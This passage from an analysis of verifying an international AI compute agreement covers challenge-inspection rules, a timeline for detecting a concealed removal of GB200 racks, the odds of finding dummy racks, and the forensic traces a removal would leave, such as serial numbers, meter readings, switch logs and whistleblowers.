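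Seals could reduce the work, but sealing every rack would be impractical because technicians open racks often. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's 54-day training run, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about 47 interruptions a day. Many would not require opening a rack, but even a fraction of them would keep inspectors busy replacing seals. Sealing the building's unused doors and putting cameras on the others would make more sense, since a technician swapping a part doesn't need to take a whole rack outside.

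Under the draft, a party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves, the suspected state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the state a day before it has to record anything and does not let inspectors search people as they leave.

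The approval process is the weak point. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected party would also have to approve the inspectors, which gives it another chance to stall unless lists of inspectors are ready in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it.

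Scher and colleagues would probably answer that neither country would join without such control and both would keep using their own intelligence. A veto would also look bad. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach and presume it indicates a real violation, as in nuclear verification. That would put pressure on a state that refused, but it would not produce a count of the chips.

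The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. That seems more than enough for the few false alarms expected if notices are honest, but a state could use up its rival's inspections by sending empty trucks to the docks of 20 data centers where no hardware was being removed.

A party can also begin with a question instead of an inspection. The other side has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Asking is cheaper and less hostile, and would settle many cases. But it would also give a guilty owner five days' warning before an inspection, so a verifier should order satellite images before sending the question.

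Baker and colleagues concentrate on what happens inside the data center. They distinguish between accounting for the use of known data centers and making sure that no hidden ones exist. A concealed relocation makes both tasks necessary, because the chips leave a known site for a hidden one. They regard satellite images and open sources as supplements that are less robust than their six main methods, which include security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and information from staff.

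One of these methods uses power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a site has done. Separate trusted chips would repeat parts of the declared work to check that the owner had described it correctly, and the declared work should add up to the sensor total. If an owner replaced racks with electric heaters, the site would use power that its computing couldn't account for. But if the owner admitted that the halls were doing less work, the totals would match, and inspectors would need to check the register to discover that the racks were gone.

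These methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress, and they say that tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be designed. Their study covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a system built to their specification might miss a smaller, faster run that broke the strictest proposed ban.

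### From a satellite alert to a count

The timetable below applies the rules proposed by Scher and colleagues to the example of removing 550 GB200 racks. The site has 1,100 racks, and a crew has spent the week draining and packing half of them. Trucks take away 20 loads a day on Saturday and Sunday, between 7:00 and 17:00. A thermal image has already shown that one hall went cold on Friday. The 24-hour limit for access comes from their draft, and the other delays are assumptions.

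| Hours after the first image | Time | What the verifiers do | Loads already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday 10:30 | A satellite photographs three trucks at the cold hall's docks | 7 |
| 3 | Saturday 13:30 | An analyst receives the image and finds no transfer notice for the site | 13 |
| 5 | Saturday 15:30 | A radar satellite shows trucks at the same docks | 17 |
| 8 | Saturday 18:30 | A government requests a challenge inspection | 20 |
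| 26 | Sunday 12:30 | The Executive Council approves | 31 |
| 38 | Monday 00:30 | Foreign officials reach the gate and start searching vehicles | 40 |
| 50 | Monday 12:30 | The deadline for access arrives and inspectors enter | 40 |
| 59 | Monday 21:30 | Four teams finish checking 1,100 rack positions | 40 |

The verifiers act quickly here but still search none of the trucks that carry racks. Approval in 18 hours would be very fast for two rival governments on a weekend. If the council took a week, the verifiers would still miss those trucks, and the owner would have more time to install the racks elsewhere or refill the hall.

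Officials who already lived near the site would do better. If they could start searching vehicles as soon as they had approval, they would catch the last nine loads. If they had a permanent right to check every truck, they would catch the first load on Saturday morning without needing a satellite. Satellites are therefore mainly useful at sites where no officials are checking trucks at the gate.

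If the owner instead removed the hardware more slowly, at three loads a day over two weeks, and the same alert came on the first Saturday, only about seven loads would be gone when the inspectors entered on Monday. But three trucks a day barely change the traffic at a busy site, so the alert would probably never come. A faster removal is easier to detect by satellite but harder for inspectors to interrupt, so an owner who understood this would look for a pace in between.

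The owner would not have to choose if the removal were small. Four loads could carry 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they would leave by nine in the morning, before the first satellite image.

In every one of these cases, if the register was complete, the inspectors would discover on Monday that racks were missing. They would see 550 empty positions, or four truckloads' worth, and would know the missing racks' serial numbers. At two minutes per position, the count takes four teams about nine hours.

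The owner could make it harder by filling the gaps with dummy racks. Inspectors would then have to open racks and test what was inside, which takes much longer. If m of N racks are dummies and inspectors open n at random, the chance that they find at least one dummy is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

when m is small. At a site with 550 racks, 1,000 H100-equivalents amount to only six. Opening 50 racks would give about a 44 percent chance of finding a dummy, and a 95 percent chance would require opening 216. If each took 20 minutes, four teams would need 18 hours. If the owner had replaced 55 racks, however, opening 28 would be enough for the same 95 percent.

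The owner could also borrow real racks from another declared site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors would discover this if they compared serial numbers with the register. Relabeled racks might still pass, so inspectors would also want to freeze movements at the owner's other sites. New START had pre-inspection restrictions for a similar reason, and inspectors read the identifiers of the missiles at the base at that time.

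### What could still prove a removal

After hardware has been removed, the strongest evidence is a registered serial number whose rack can't be found. The number identifies the hardware, and the owner must then produce either the rack or a certificate of its destruction. If inspectors later find a rack with that number at an undeclared site, the owner can dispute very little. However, serial numbers don't show when a rack left, and they don't help with unregistered hardware.

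Electrical records could help with both. The power company would have its own copy of the meter readings, which the data center's owner could not easily alter. If a hall once drew 100 megawatts and now holds 34 megawatts of equipment, the difference would need an explanation, even if there were no register. The owner might say that the missing machines were not AI chips, and the meter readings alone could not disprove that.

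The network equipment may provide more specific evidence, because switches normally record when a connection goes dead. If the owner left the switches behind, inspectors could find records of nearly 40,000 connections to the missing racks, grouped by rack, that all ended within the same few days. Loose cables, open coolant hoses and empty power feeds would support the same count. This evidence is less durable than uranium dust, since a careful crew could take the switches, erase the logs and remove the cables. But removing everything would itself be odd in a hall that was supposedly waiting for new servers.

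A verifier could detect later edits to the logs by collecting a short digital fingerprint of each day's file, like those that protect satellite images. The owner would keep the logs, which may contain trade secrets, and hand them over only during an investigation.

A removal needs technicians, drivers, guards and managers, any of whom could reveal what the records omit. Scher and colleagues want to protect anyone who reports a removal from retaliation, with asylum for them and their families. If 60 people knew about a removal and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 70 percent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively ready for use but are unsure how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

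That calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to report, which is doubtful. The assumption may well hold for 60 employees of a commercial data center, but 60 soldiers from one unit might all stay silent. The crew may also not know that it is doing anything wrong. A driver who moves sealed crates between warehouses has nothing to report until an investigator asks about that weekend, so it makes sense to interview drivers and dock workers early, while they still remember where they went.
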